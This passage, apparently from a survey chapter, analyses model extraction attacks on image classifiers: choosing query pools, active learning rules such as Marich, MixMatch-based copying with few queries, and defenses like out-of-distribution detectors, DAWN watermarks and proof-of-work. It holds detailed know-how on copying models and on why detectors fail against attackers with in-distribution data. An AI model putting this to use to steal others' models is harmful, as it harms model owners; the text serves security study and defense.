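The overlap figures depend on what counts as overlap. Orekondy and colleagues counted a bird class as overlapping only if the public collection had the same species. ImageNet's "hummingbird" did not count toward the victim's three hummingbird species, though pictures of hummingbirds must help to copy a bird classifier. Atli and colleagues state that CIFAR-10 doesn't overlap with ImageNet, but later explain a detection result by saying that the two contain the same or related classes.

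Orekondy and colleagues also varied the overlap directly by merging ImageNet, OpenImages and the training sets of all four victims into a pool of 2.2 million images, then reducing the share of the victim's images or classes in it. With random sampling, the surrogate's accuracy hardly changed. This test could not have shown much, because a random sample of 60,000 images from the full pool contains only about 640 of the Caltech256 training images and about 160 of the bird images, and removing so few should make little difference. The distillation results of Frank and Davis are better evidence, since their CIFAR-10 student lost little accuracy when ImageNet images from outside the task's classes replaced the original ones.

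The effect of image statistics is harder to separate from the effect of content. The cleanest comparison is a small one from Copycat CNN. Most of the face datasets were in grayscale, and Correia-Silva and colleagues found that surrogates trained on color versions of the public images were about 2% less accurate than those trained on grayscale versions. Both versions showed the same things, so the difference must come from their appearance.

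Atli and colleagues made a much larger change by using the retinal scans to query the other four victims. Accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. The scans share no classes with those tasks and look nothing like their images, but they also look alike. The experiment therefore shows that a public collection can be a bad pool, but not whether the unfamiliar appearance or the lack of variety caused the drop. The crosswalk victim suggests that variety matters more, at least for an easy task, since ordinary photographs were enough to copy a classifier of satellite images.

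Pre-training on ImageNet is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Suppose an owner takes a public ImageNet network and replaces and trains only its last layer. The remaining layers turn an image *x* into a list of features φ(*x*), which has 512 entries for ResNet-34. The new layer computes the logit of class *k* as *w_k* · φ(*x*) + *b_k*, so the victim's probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{v_a(x)}{v_b(x)} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot\varphi(x) + (b_a - b_b)$$

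An attacker who starts from the same public network can compute φ(*x*) for any image. Each soft label then gives one linear equation with 513 unknowns for each pair of classes. In principle, 513 images with sufficiently different features determine all the unknowns, whatever the images show. Even a class that is never the top prediction can be copied, because small probabilities enter the equations in the same way as large ones. Hard labels don't give these equations, which is consistent with the poor results for birds.

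The owners in these experiments also trained the earlier layers further, so the attacker's features only approximately match the victim's. But if the argument is right, public images should work much less well on a victim that never trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues tested this on two small victim networks that they trained from scratch, while the surrogates still started from ImageNet weights.

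| Victim | Victim accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained on ImageNet | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The surrogate's architecture mattered little. Replacing ResNet-34 with VGG-16 lowered the surrogate's score by about five points against the pre-trained victims and raised it slightly against the others. Replacing the pre-trained victims with small networks lowered the ResNet-34 surrogate's score by 40 points for traffic signs and 27 for CIFAR-10. The most likely reason is that the surrogate shared pre-training with the original victims, although the small networks also differed in architecture and training method, and probably received smaller images.

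None of the three studies changed the surrogate's starting weights while keeping the victim and the queries fixed, so their results don't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the queries. In Copycat CNN, the queries for the facial expression surrogate were unrelated to the task, but the surrogate started from a network trained on the related task of recognizing faces.

### Where public images fail

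Some classes almost never appear among the labels the victim returns. The Emotion API had an eighth class, contempt, which it assigned to fewer than 60 of the 3.42 million images. At that rate, collecting 5,000 examples of contempt would take at least 285 million queries. Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped the class, so their surrogate could not recognize contempt. Mei and colleagues describe attacks that instead synthesize images to maximize the victim's confidence, and Black-Box Ripper uses this idea to produce examples of a chosen class.

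A surrogate is also less accurate on classes that the victim assigns to only a few query images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Atli and colleagues, the victim labeled few of the 100,000 ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse". The surrogate's accuracy was 11 percentage points below the victim's for deer and 17 points below for horses, but only 2 points below for automobiles.

Judging a surrogate only by its share of the victim's accuracy makes medical tasks look easier to copy than they are. In the original Knockoff Nets experiment, the retina surrogate reached 47.7% accuracy with ImageNet queries, or 82% of the victim's 58.1%. But the test set had 200 scans from each of five classes, so guessing gives 20%. The victim beat guessing by 38.1 points and the surrogate by 27.7, or 73% as much. Querying with the victim's own training images raised this share to 90%.

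Orekondy and colleagues also note that the retina victim model gave confident predictions for every image, including photographs of everyday things. Such predictions resemble hard labels, which may partly explain why the copy was weaker.

A service may also return no answer for an unrelated image. Orekondy and colleagues tested a commercial service that detects faces and returns attributes for each one, so they had to query it with photographs of faces, either 220,000 of celebrities or 98,000 cropped from OpenImages. The surrogates reached between 76% and 82% of the service's accuracy, for about $30 in queries. The OpenImages faces, which were more varied, produced the better surrogate. This attack is closer to one with in-distribution data than to one with unrelated images.

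### Detecting and answering unfamiliar queries

A service's owner can try to detect unrelated images because they look different from its normal traffic. Atli and colleagues placed a second classifier in front of the victim model to separate task images from everything else. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with logistic regression, and trained that layer on the victim's data and 90,000 ImageNet images. They left out task images whose classes also appear in ImageNet, then tested the detector on other ImageNet images and on OpenImages.

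| Victim's task | ImageNet queries caught | OpenImages queries caught | Task images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 63% | 61% | 56–59% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Retinas | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The detector worked best for specialized tasks whose images look nothing like ordinary photographs. It did about as well on OpenImages, which it had never trained on, so it had not simply learned to recognize ImageNet. For Caltech256, it flagged more than 40% of legitimate images, and Atli and colleagues consider it unusable there.

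The overlap between Caltech256 and ImageNet only partly explains that failure. Two older methods, which classify each query using the victim's output probabilities, caught 87% and 88% of the ImageNet queries while passing the same 56% of task images. But they were no more practical, because they caught only 13% and 11% when Atli and colleagues set them to pass 95% of the task images.

Even where the detector did well, an owner who acted on each query separately would mostly be acting on false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one query in a hundred to the bird classifier comes from an attacker. Of 10,000 queries, the detector would flag 93 of the attacker's 100 and 693 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so 88% of its alarms would be false. Counting alarms by customer would be more reliable, because an attacker sending 1,000 ImageNet images would trigger about 930 alarms, while an ordinary customer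 sending as many images would trigger about 70. This assumes that ordinary customers send images like those in the test set, but real users also send blurred pictures and irrelevant ones by mistake.

An owner can also give misleading answers to unfamiliar queries instead of blocking them, as Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify this method as adaptive detection and response. More recent defenses build on the same idea. According to Wang and Luan, AdvFT (2024) distorts the features the victim model computes for out-of-distribution queries, and CIP (2023) scores how unfamiliar each query is and selectively poisons the answers. Such defenses can also mislead honest users, as the altered victim model of Shafran and colleagues did.

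A milder response is to require more computation for each suspicious query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) have the client solve a computational puzzle before receiving an answer, and the puzzle is harder for queries that reveal more about the model. Honest users with unusual images still get correct answers, but more slowly.

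### When the queries look like ordinary use

All these responses need some difference between the attacker's queries and everyone else's. Let *p*(*x*) now be the probability that an ordinary user sends input *x* and *q*(*x*) the probability that the attacker does. If a detector judges each query by itself and flags *x* with probability *d*(*x*), then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,d(x) - \sum_x p(x)\,d(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|$$

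The left side is the share of the attacker's queries the detector catches minus the share of ordinary queries it flags by mistake. The right side is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the detector then flags both groups equally often. This limit holds for any classifier. The earlier bound on the surrogate's error shrinks under the same condition, so the attacker with the best data for copying the victim is also the hardest to detect.

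Atli and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have plenty of in-distribution data, because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply images for almost any task. They argue that detection cannot prevent extraction by such an attacker as long as a service sells large numbers of cheap queries. This argument is stronger for birds and traffic signs than for retinal scans, which are harder to collect. In 2025, Mei and colleagues still assumed that attackers typically have little or no access to the victim's training data and must query with substitute or generated images. Both descriptions may be right about different attackers, but a defense tested only against attackers who lack in-distribution data hasn't been tested on the harder case.

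Some defenses don't depend on recognizing unfamiliar queries. Atli and colleagues point to DAWN, which occasionally returns a false answer to watermark any surrogate model trained on its answers. The owner can use the watermark to show that a model is a copy, but only if the attacker makes that model available for queries. DAWN worked on surrogates from the Knockoff Nets attack. The false answers may be unacceptable for some services, such as malware detection.

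Wang and Luan describe a 2025 defense by Wang and colleagues that alters the victim's answers in a similar way but with a harsher effect. The answers remain accurate enough for normal use, but a surrogate trained on them learns a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. In principle, this could also work on in-distribution queries, since the signal is in the answers and the owner doesn't have to identify the attacker first. The defense does not stop the attacker from training a copy, and anyone who later relies on that copy is also exposed to the backdoor.

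## Choosing which items in a pool to query

An attacker with a million public photographs and a budget of 10,000 queries has to leave out 99% of them. Drawing at random is the simplest way to choose. The alternative is active learning, a family of methods that researchers developed to save on human annotation. For extraction it works as follows:

1. The attacker queries the victim with a random first batch and trains a surrogate on the answers.
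2. The attacker runs the surrogate on every image left in the pool and scores how useful its label would be.
3. The attacker queries the highest-scoring images and adds the answers to the query set.
4. The attacker retrains the surrogate and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Scoring takes computation but no queries, since it needs only the surrogate.

### Three ways to score an image

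The most common score measures the surrogate's uncertainty. If *s_k*(*x*) is the surrogate's probability for class *k*, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H(x) = -\sum_k s_k(x)\log s_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when the surrogate assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. Two simpler methods use only the highest class probabilities. Least-confidence sampling queries the images whose top class has the lowest probability, and margin sampling queries those with the smallest gap in probability between the top two classes.

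A second kind of score rewards diversity. In k-center selection, the attacker describes each image by the features φ(*x*) that the surrogate computes from it, then picks the image furthest from anything already in the query set *Q*:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x\,\in\,\text{pool}}\;\min_{z\in Q}\;\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(z)\rVert$$

The chosen image joins *Q*, so the next pick usually comes from a different region.

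The attacker can also train several surrogates on the same answers, starting from different weights, and query the images on which they disagree. If *n_k* of *M* surrogates choose class *k*, the entropy of their votes is

$$V(x) = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M}\log\frac{n_k}{M}$$

In the hypothetical pool below, each score picks a different image. The probabilities and distances come from one surrogate, and the votes from that surrogate and two others.

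| Image | Probabilities | Entropy | Distance to nearest query | Votes | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | cat 0.40, dog 0.35, deer 0.25 | **1.08** | 2 | cat, cat, cat | 0 |
| Ship seen from above | ship 0.90, airplane 0.10 | 0.33 | **9** | ship, ship, ship | 0 |
| Delivery van | truck 0.70, automobile 0.30 | 0.61 | 3 | truck, truck, automobile | **0.64** |

Selecting by entropy picks the cat, although all three surrogates already rank the same class first. K-center selection picks the ship because the attacker has queried nothing like it, regardless of the surrogate's confidence. Selecting by the surrogates' votes picks the van. The best choice depends on how much the victim's answer would change the surrogate, which the attacker can't know before querying.

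### What the theory promises

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, show how choosing queries can reduce the number needed, using a victim model that labels points on a line −1 below some threshold and +1 above it. To find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, an attacker can query the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Seven queries are enough, because 2⁷ is more than 100. Random queries would take on the order of 100, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. For a flat boundary in *d* dimensions, choosing the queries reduces the number from roughly *d*/ε to roughly *d* log(1/ε), under certain assumptions about the data.

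The halving strategy requires the attacker to be able to query whichever point it selects next. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker's pool has no points between 0.3 and 0.7. The attacker then cannot narrow the interval containing the threshold to a width below 0.4, whatever the order of queries. An attacker who can construct inputs freely could continue narrowing it.

Active learning theory distinguishes pool-based learning from query synthesis. In pool-based learning, the pool comes from the task's own distribution, and the guarantees concern errors on that distribution. In query synthesis, the learner may construct any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues link extraction to query synthesis because the attacker may know nothing about the victim's data. Their central observation is that a query-synthesis learner that reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after *q* queries is also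 an extraction attack with the same error, probability and number of queries. The attacker runs the learner and uses the victim's answers in place of an annotator's labels.

This works very well against simple victim models. For a linear classifier of digit images with 64 inputs, 900 hard labels were enough to recover the boundary's direction with an error of at most 0.0001, and those queries cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues combined construction with selection by generating random points, querying the one nearest the surrogate's boundary, retraining the surrogate and repeating. This was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues, which uses several queries for each search for the boundary.

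These attackers know what kind of model they are copying, and its form limits the shape of the boundary. A deep image classifier has no single threshold to search for. Neither version of the theory covers an attacker who queries a CIFAR-10 victim only with ImageNet photographs either, because the pool doesn't come from the task and the attacker doesn't construct inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether selection helps in that case.

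Choosing queries adaptively can even hurt the attacker. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defense that draws a slightly different linear classifier to answer each query. Their active learning attacks failed to recover the model, while a learner that did not choose its queries adaptively succeeded. This is probably because the classifiers disagree mostly near the decision boundary, where the active learning attacks send their queries.

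### Attacks that select from public pools

ActiveThief (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the four-step loop to unlabeled public images and text. *ALDEN* (2026), which uses active learning to extract private data from retrieval systems, reports that ActiveThief needed only 10% to 30% of the query budget. That figure does not show how much more accurate the surrogate was than one trained on a random selection of the same size.

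Knockoff Nets also has an adaptive version that uses the public images' category labels. The attacker first draws from all categories, then more often from those whose images earn high rewards. An image earns a higher reward if the victim is confident about it, if it adds to the variety of the victim's answers, or if the surrogate's prediction differs from the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues found that this used queries more efficiently than random choice in some settings.

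Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, provide the most detailed comparison with random selection. Their attacker receives only hard labels and applies three filters in every round:

1. **Entropy.** The attacker keeps the images about which the surrogate is least certain.
2. **Diversity.** For each of these, the attacker computes how the entropy would change with each pixel, groups the images by the result and keeps those nearest the centers of the groups.
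3. **Mismatch.** The attacker finds the past queries on which the surrogate fits the victim's answers worst and keeps the new images most similar to them.

The third filter estimates where the two models differ without querying the victim. For the CIFAR-10 victim, the attacker starts with 500 random images. The next round begins with about 750 uncertain images, and the two later filters each keep 80%, leaving about 480 to send. Later batches are larger. The entropy filter comes first because it is the fastest and has to process the whole pool.

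Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random selection and four standard rules: entropy, least confidence, margin and k-center. The table gives average accuracies. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters, and BBC News and AG News are collections of news articles.

| Victim | Pool | Surrogate | Queries | Random | Best standard rule | Marich | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | EMNIST | logistic regression | 1,863 | 46.9% | 52.6% | 74.0% | 90.8% |
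| MNIST, logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | logistic regression | 959 | 69.2% | 79.1% | 81.1% | 90.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | EMNIST | convolutional | 6,317 | 82.5% | 85.5% | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | small convolutional | 8,429 | 40.7% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | pre-trained ResNet18 | 8,429 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.7% | 91.8% |
| BBC News, BERT | AG News | BERT | 474 | 76.3% | 79.3% | 85.5% | 98.6% |

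Some of these figures differ within the paper. For Marich in the second row, both results tables give 81.06%, but the main text gives 86.83%, which is the result for the convolutional surrogate in the third row. For the third row, the appendix lists 1,863 queries, but the batch sizes it specifies add up to about 6,300.

Marich had the highest average in every row, but the comparison favors it somewhat. Karmakar and Basu chose its starting set and batch size separately for each experiment by trying different values, and the query counts exclude the queries an attacker would need for those trials. Karmakar and Basu also did not run ActiveThief or Knockoff Nets, because both need the victim's full probabilities. They argue that Marich is more efficient because earlier active learning attacks begin at 10,000 queries, but a smaller budget alone doesn't show that an attack uses its queries better.

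### How much selection adds

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues write that attackers can use earlier answers to design more informative queries and so need fewer of them. The benefit differs greatly between the two CIFAR-10 rows, which have the same victim, pool and budget. Marich improved on random selection by 15.5 percentage points with a small convolutional surrogate but by only 1.2 points with a pre-trained ResNet18. The ResNet18 results varied between runs by about one point with Marich and two with random selection, so the 1.2-point difference may be due to chance.

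Changing the surrogate affected accuracy far more than changing the queries. With random images, the ResNet18 was almost 30 points more accurate than the small network. It had already learned from other photographs, while the small network learned only from 8,429 answers. An attacker who could improve either the surrogate or the queries, but not both, would do better to start from a pre-trained network. The experiment is also weak evidence about unrelated pools. Karmakar and Basu describe the ImageNet classes as different from those of CIFAR-10, but ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and several kinds of truck, and CIFAR-10 has classes for both.

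The query budget should also affect how much a selection rule helps. When the budget is as large as the pool, every rule selects the same images and the gain is zero. For smaller budgets, Shafran and colleagues cite active learning studies on CIFAR-10 in which the best methods improved accuracy by up to 7% with 5% of the dataset labeled and up to 5% with 10%. Those studies select from the task's own images, where even a random batch is useful. A larger budget also leaves less room for improvement. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the attacker who queried with half the training set was within 3.5 points of the victim, so a perfect selection rule could hardly have gained more than that.

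Marich's gains don't follow the number of queries in this way, because the tasks and surrogates also differ. They correspond more closely to how poorly random selection did. The two largest gains, 27.1 and 15.5 points, came where random queries gave less than 50% accuracy. In the third row, where random queries gave 82.5%, Marich added 4.3 points. The gain for BBC News was 9.1 points, but its size is uncertain because accuracy with random selection varied by about 17 points between runs.

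The first two rows have the same victim, so comparing them also shows whether a rule that works well on one pool works well on another. The figures below are percentage points above or below random selection.

| Selection rule | EMNIST letters, 1,863 queries | CIFAR-10 photographs, 959 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Marich | +27.1 | +11.9 |
| Margin | +5.7 | +8.8 |
| Least confidence | +5.1 | +4.6 |
| Entropy | +2.5 | +9.9 |
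| K-center | +0.7 | −12.9 |

Marich stays first, but the standard rules change order. Entropy moves from fourth place to second. K-center selection makes almost no difference with letters and does much worse than random choice with photographs. An attacker who picked a rule based on results with one pool could therefore lose accuracy with another.

On letters, entropy alone reached 49.4% and Marich reached 74.0%. Marich also begins with an entropy filter, so most of the difference must come from its other two filters or its tuned settings.

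The choice of pool also had a large effect. Randomly chosen photographs gave a surrogate 22 points more accurate than randomly chosen letters, with about half as many queries. This is surprising because the victim classifies handwritten digits. The reason may be that a logistic regression uses the same weights for every input, so photographs, which vary in every pixel, reveal more of those weights than letters on a black background. Of the five selection rules, only Marich made a bigger difference than the change of pool, and only with letters.

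### Why early scores can mislead

The scores in the first rounds come from a surrogate trained on only a few hundred answers. If most of the pool is unrelated to the task, an image may have high entropy only because it is unlike anything in the first batch.

Suppose the victim classifies birds and 2% of the pool shows birds. A random first batch of 500 images contains about ten. After training on it, the surrogate is slightly better at birds than at everything else, so perhaps 10% of the bird images and 30% of the others have an entropy high enough to be chosen. The share of birds in the next batch is then

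$$\frac{0.02\times 0.10}{0.02\times 0.10 + 0.98\times 0.30} \approx 0.7\%$$

The rule selects three or four birds in 500 images, compared with ten in a random batch. Unrelated images can still help train the surrogate, as the results for public collections showed, but it retrains mostly on them, and its next scores may be no better.

K-center selection has a similar weakness, because the images furthest from all earlier queries are often the most unusual in the pool. This may be why it failed with photographs. Karmakar and Basu also found that results with entropy sampling often varied widely. They cite Lewis and Gale, who used the method on text and warned in 1994 that a learner without an initial classifier may sample at random for a long time before it finds an example of a rare class. A surrogate trained on a mostly irrelevant first batch may be little better than no surrogate.

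Irrelevant answers use up the query budget, and Shafran and colleagues point out that the surrogate also uses part of its capacity to learn them. They modeled the task and the attacker's queries as two bell curves and found that even a small difference between the curves sharply reduced the chance that a query was informative.

The adaptive version of Knockoff Nets rewards queries that the victim answers confidently, treating confidence as a sign of relevance. But the attacker learns the confidence only after sending the query, and the victim can be confident about irrelevant inputs. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the MNLI victim was more than 90% confident about 45% of random text inputs. Softening the probabilities with a temperature of 2 cut that share to 0.01%, so softened probabilities would separate nonsense from real sentences much better. Real sentences on the wrong subject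 would be harder to reject than random text.

### Selection compared with better data

Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. Rough comparisons between studies support this. On CIFAR-10, Shafran and colleagues' attacker reached 79.21% accuracy with 5,000 randomly chosen training images, while Karmakar and Basu reached 71.65% with 8,429 selected ImageNet images and a pre-trained surrogate. The first attacker also received soft labels, but these made little difference when the queries were training images. On MNIST, Juuti and colleagues' surrogate reached 82.9% agreement after training on only 100 natural digits. With Marich, a logistic regression copy reached 81.1% accuracy after 959 photographs, although the two results use different measures and different victims.

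A more recent study, by Baltz and colleagues in 2026, had a similar result. The attackers had fresh in-distribution data, and the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets copied the chest X-ray classifier about as closely as the attack with a fixed set of queries did. Choosing queries adaptively adds little when almost any item in the pool is useful.

Selection is more valuable when the query budget is extremely small. The 2025 graph attack by Podhajski and colleagues uses clustering to select diverse items before the first query, so it avoids misleading early scores. On the Reddit graph, the clustering added 5.6 points of accuracy, although how the attack trains the surrogate contributed far more.

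## Unlabeled data that is never sent to the victim

An attacker who queries 250 images from a pool of 50,000 still has the other 49,750. Most attacks described so far either ignore those images or use them only to choose the next queries. With semi-supervised learning, the attacker also trains the surrogate on these images, without sending them to the victim.

Unlabeled images help because they show how the inputs are distributed. If a pool contains two groups of similar images with few in between, the border between two classes probably runs through the gap, and a handful of the victim's answers is enough to label each group. This assumes that the groups match the victim's classes, which is reasonable for images from the victim's task but doubtful for unrelated ones.

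### MixMatch step by step

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined several semi-supervised techniques into one procedure for training with few labels. In extraction, the victim's answers replace the human labels. At every training step, the attacker takes a batch of queried images and an equally large batch of unqueried ones, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker flips and crops the images at random, making one altered copy of each queried image and two of each unqueried image.
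2. The surrogate classifies both copies of an unqueried image, and the attacker averages the predictions. If one is cat 0.5, dog 0.3, deer 0.2 and the other is cat 0.7, dog 0.2, deer 0.1, the average is cat 0.60, dog 0.25, deer 0.15.
3. The attacker sharpens this guess by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives cat 0.81, dog 0.14, deer 0.05. This is the temperature operation from distillation with τ = 0.5, so it makes the guess more confident.
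4. The attacker blends each image with another one drawn at random from both batches, and blends their labels in the same proportion. The first image always keeps at least half the weight. If the cat keeps 80% and the other image is a queried truck, the new label is cat 0.65, dog 0.11, deer 0.04, truck 0.20.
5. The attacker adds up two losses, one for each batch, and adjusts the surrogate to reduce the total.

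Let *X′* be the blended queried images with labels *y*, *U′* the blended unqueried images with guesses *g*, and *K* the number of classes. The total loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X'} H\big(y, s(x)\big) + \frac{w}{K\,|U'|}\sum_{(u,g)\in U'}\lVert g - s(u)\rVert^2$$

The second term uses a squared difference because, unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, so a confident but wrong guess does less damage. The weight *w* starts low, while the surrogate's guesses are still poor, and rises over the first 16,000 steps to its full value, which is 75 for CIFAR-10.

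Berthelot and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time on CIFAR-10, using true labels:

| Version | Accuracy, 250 labels | Accuracy, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MixMatch | 88.20% | 94.00% |
| One altered copy, so no averaging | 82.91% | 91.94% |
| No sharpening | 72.17% | 89.41% |
| Blending labeled images only | 67.84% | 90.78% |
| No blending | 60.89% | 89.03% |

Sharpening and blending matter most, especially with few labels. Older semi-supervised methods reached only 47% to 64% accuracy with 250 labels and the same unlabeled images, so an attacker needs a good training method as well as the images.

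### Extraction with 250 queries

Jagielski and colleagues applied MixMatch to extraction in 2019. Their attacker had all of the victim's training images but not their labels, and queried the victim with a small share of them. The victims were 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on SVHN. The last column gives the accuracy Berthelot and colleagues got with the same number of true labels and no victim.

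| Dataset | Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch | MixMatch, agreement | MixMatch, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 88.79% | 88.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 91.39% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 93.99% | 93.76% |
| SVHN | 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% | 96.38% | 96.22% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.47% | 96.87% | 97.45% | 96.73% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% | 97.61% | 97.11% |

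On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. MixMatch's gain over ordinary training with the same number of queries shrinks as that number grows. On CIFAR-10, it was 34.6 percentage points with 250 queries and 6.8 with 4,000.

The victim's answers were no better than true labels. In five of the six comparisons they gave slightly lower accuracy, by up to 1.6 points. The two columns come from separate experiments, so differences of about a point may be due to chance, but if the victim's answers were much more informative than true labels, they should have given clearly higher accuracy. This supports the view that the victim is only a source of labels, though here too it was labeling its own training images. At the 2024 price of four cents each, 250 human labels would cost $10.

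The agreement scores don't show much copying either. They are only 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the accuracies, and Jagielski and colleagues did not measure how often a MixMatch model trained on true labels agrees with the same victims.

### The rotation loss and a victim trained on Instagram

Jagielski and colleagues' Instagram victim, whose answers were more useful than the public labels, was a network with 193 million parameters that its owner had trained on one billion images. On ImageNet, its top prediction was correct for 84.2% of images, and its top five predictions included the true class for 97.2%. The attacker had all the ImageNet training images and queried the victim with either 10% of them (about 130,000) or the full set.

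When the attacker queried only 10%, the surrogate also learned from the rest through a rotation loss. The surrogate's second-to-last layer feeds two classifiers. One predicts the ImageNet class, and the other predicts whether the attacker has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Let *R_j* be the *j*-th rotation and *r_j* the probability that the second classifier gives to it. For *N* images, the loss is

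$$L_R = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log r_j\big(R_j(x_i)\big)$$

The attacker rotated the images, so they know the correct rotation for every copy. The network has to detect features such as heads and legs to tell an upright dog from one turned on its side, and those features also help it recognize dogs.

The table gives top-5 accuracy for two surrogates, ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-200. "Public labels" are ImageNet's own labels, so training on them did not involve the victim.

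| Surrogate | Images labeled | Public labels | Victim's answers | Public labels, rotation | Victim's answers, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.27% | 82.76% |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.10% | 86.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | | |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | | |

Surrogates trained on the victim's answers scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than those trained on the public labels in every comparison. For the larger surrogate with 10% of the images, adding the rotation loss helped about as much as using the victim's answers instead of the public labels. Public labels with the rotation loss gave a slightly better model than the victim's answers without it. Labeling ten times as many images helped far more than either, adding more than 9 points.

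Unlike the CIFAR-10 experiments, these include a control that never queried the victim. This ResNet-200, trained on 10% of the public labels, had a top-5 agreement of 84.96% with the victim. Training with the victim's answers raised this to 86.36%, and adding the rotation loss raised it to 88.16%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from learning the same task. Limiting the victim's output to its five highest probabilities made almost no difference, and the larger surrogate with rotation still reached 86.11% accuracy.

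On ImageNet, the rotation loss added 1.4 points to the larger surrogate trained on the victim's answers and practically nothing to the smaller one, while MixMatch had added 34.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries. Part of the difference comes from how much the attacker left unlabeled. The victim labeled one image in 200 in that CIFAR-10 run, compared with one in ten on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 run with 4,000 queries is closest to the ImageNet proportion, and MixMatch added 6.8 points there.

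MixMatch guesses a class for every unlabeled image and trains on the guess, so each image helps to place the borders between classes. The rotation loss improves only the features that the surrogate computes, and the borders still depend entirely on the labeled images. ImageNet is also a harder task, with 1,000 classes, many of them similar. The dataset, method and network all changed at once, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Jagielski and colleagues expected the gains on ImageNet to grow as semi-supervised methods improved.

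### The images the attacker already holds

The figure of 250 queries understates what the MixMatch attack requires, because the attacker also needs tens of thousands of in-distribution images, in this case the victim's entire training set. An attacker who could collect as many X-rays or bird photographs would already have done most of the work of building a dataset.

In Berthelot and colleagues' SVHN experiments, a larger pool of unlabeled images more than made up for having over 73,000 fewer labels. With only 250 labels, MixMatch reached 97.78% accuracy when it trained on all 604,388 images, including SVHN's extra training set. Ordinary training on the usual 73,257 images, all labeled, reached 97.41%.

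Tuning also requires labels. Berthelot and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that uses 5,000 labeled images to choose training settings. An attacker who adopts their CIFAR-10 settings benefits from those labels without counting them as queries. For a new task, the attacker might need more queries to find good settings.

The unlabeled images don't have to match the task perfectly. STL-10 has 100,000 unlabeled images from a slightly different distribution than its labeled ones. With those and 1,000 labels, MixMatch reached 89.82% accuracy, compared with 77.80% for the best earlier method, although the two methods used different networks. An attacker with only ImageNet faces a much larger mismatch.

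### MixMatch on unrelated images

*SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2024) tested four attacks with an ImageNet pool. The victims classified MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use. Each attacker could make 30,000 queries and received soft labels. Knockoff Nets trained only on the answers, while the other three attacks also used unqueried images.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT |
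|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| MixMatch | 61.3% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 71.3% | 59.2% |
| Self-supervised pre-training | 54.0% | 71.7% | 53.8% | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| SwiftThief | 95.5% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *98.5%* | *94.8%* | *96.7%* | *94.5%* | *96.7%* |

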